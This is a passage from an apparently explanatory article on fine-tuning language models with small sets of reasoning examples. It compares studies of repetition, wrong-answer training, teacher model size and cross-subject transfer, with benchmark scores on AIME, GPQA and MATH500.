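| 400 × 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned as much from 400 examples seen 128 times as from 3,200 seen 16 times, and far more than from 51,200 seen once. The smallest Qwen model did best with 6,400 examples and lost most of the gain with 400. Feuer and colleagues limited training to two passes, which ruled out this kind of repetition.

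Much of this gain came from learning to finish answers, so part of the score depends on form even when models are marked by their final answers. Olmo models finished only 24% of their answers after one pass through their examples, compared with 89% after 32 passes. The rest ran into the 30,000-token limit and usually scored nothing. After one pass through 51,200 examples, Olmo3-7B scored 11.5% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

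The examples didn't need to have correct final answers. Kopiczko and colleagues sorted a teacher model's solutions by whether the final answer was correct, then tuned one copy of Olmo3-7B on 400 correct solutions and another on 400 wrong ones, for 16 passes each. The model tuned on wrong solutions scored higher on AIME 2024 (40.0% against 37.3%) and GPQA (29.3% against 23.4%), and slightly lower on AIME 2025 (33.3% against 34.2%). The researchers suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems, which may be more useful for training. The examples seem to have mainly taught the model how to carry out a long solution, using mathematics it had already learned.

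These were recent base models, and the later stages of pretraining now often include a lot of selected maths and code, so 400 examples might not have done the same for LLaMA in 2023.

### Larger sets and other tasks

Ye and colleagues report diminishing returns beyond 800 examples, but their AIME scores don't clearly show this. Going from 400 to 800 examples raised the score from 57.5% to 63.3%, and going from 800 to 2,000 raised it to 69.6%, a slightly larger gain even though the added examples had lower quality scores. MATH500 scores leveled off at about 95%, where there was little room left to improve.

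*NaturalThoughts* (2025) disputes the "less is more" reading of s1 and LIMO. Adding more good reasoning examples kept improving its results, even when the researchers chose them at random. It also warns that small selected sets may help with easy and moderately hard problems in the subjects they cover, but not in other subjects. By contrast, the October 2026 survey concludes that the quality and structure of reasoning examples matter more than their number, and that adding more can sometimes hurt.

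Kopiczko and colleagues' results suggest why the findings differ. Training on more solutions slightly lowered peak performance when a weak teacher with 0.6 billion parameters wrote them. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, four times as much training on a larger pool raised the share of questions solved in at least one attempt from 55.0% to 66.6%.

The phrase "a thousand examples" also omits the expense of building a good teacher model. In Muennighoff and colleagues' test, the teacher, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 60.0% on AIME 2024, and s1 scored 56.7%. The small set passed on most of an ability that Google had already spent heavily to build. LIMA was small-data tuning in a stricter sense, because its thousand examples came mainly from people writing on public websites.

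Some evidence comes from outside maths. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) tuned models on about 800 selected examples and tested them on AIME, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, which runs the model's code against test cases. It reports leading results for its time in both maths and coding. It also finds that adding more reasoning examples often makes a model worse outside the subjects it was tuned on. LIMO's 22.7-point gain on GPQA, after training only on maths, is the best sign in either 2025 study that a small set can help in another subject.

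Each of these tasks has either one correct answer or a program that can test the result. Neither s1 nor LIMO was scored on advice, letters or conversation, which made up much of LIMA's test. A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Jiang and colleagues found that medical accuracy and the rate of factual errors in the explanations rose together.
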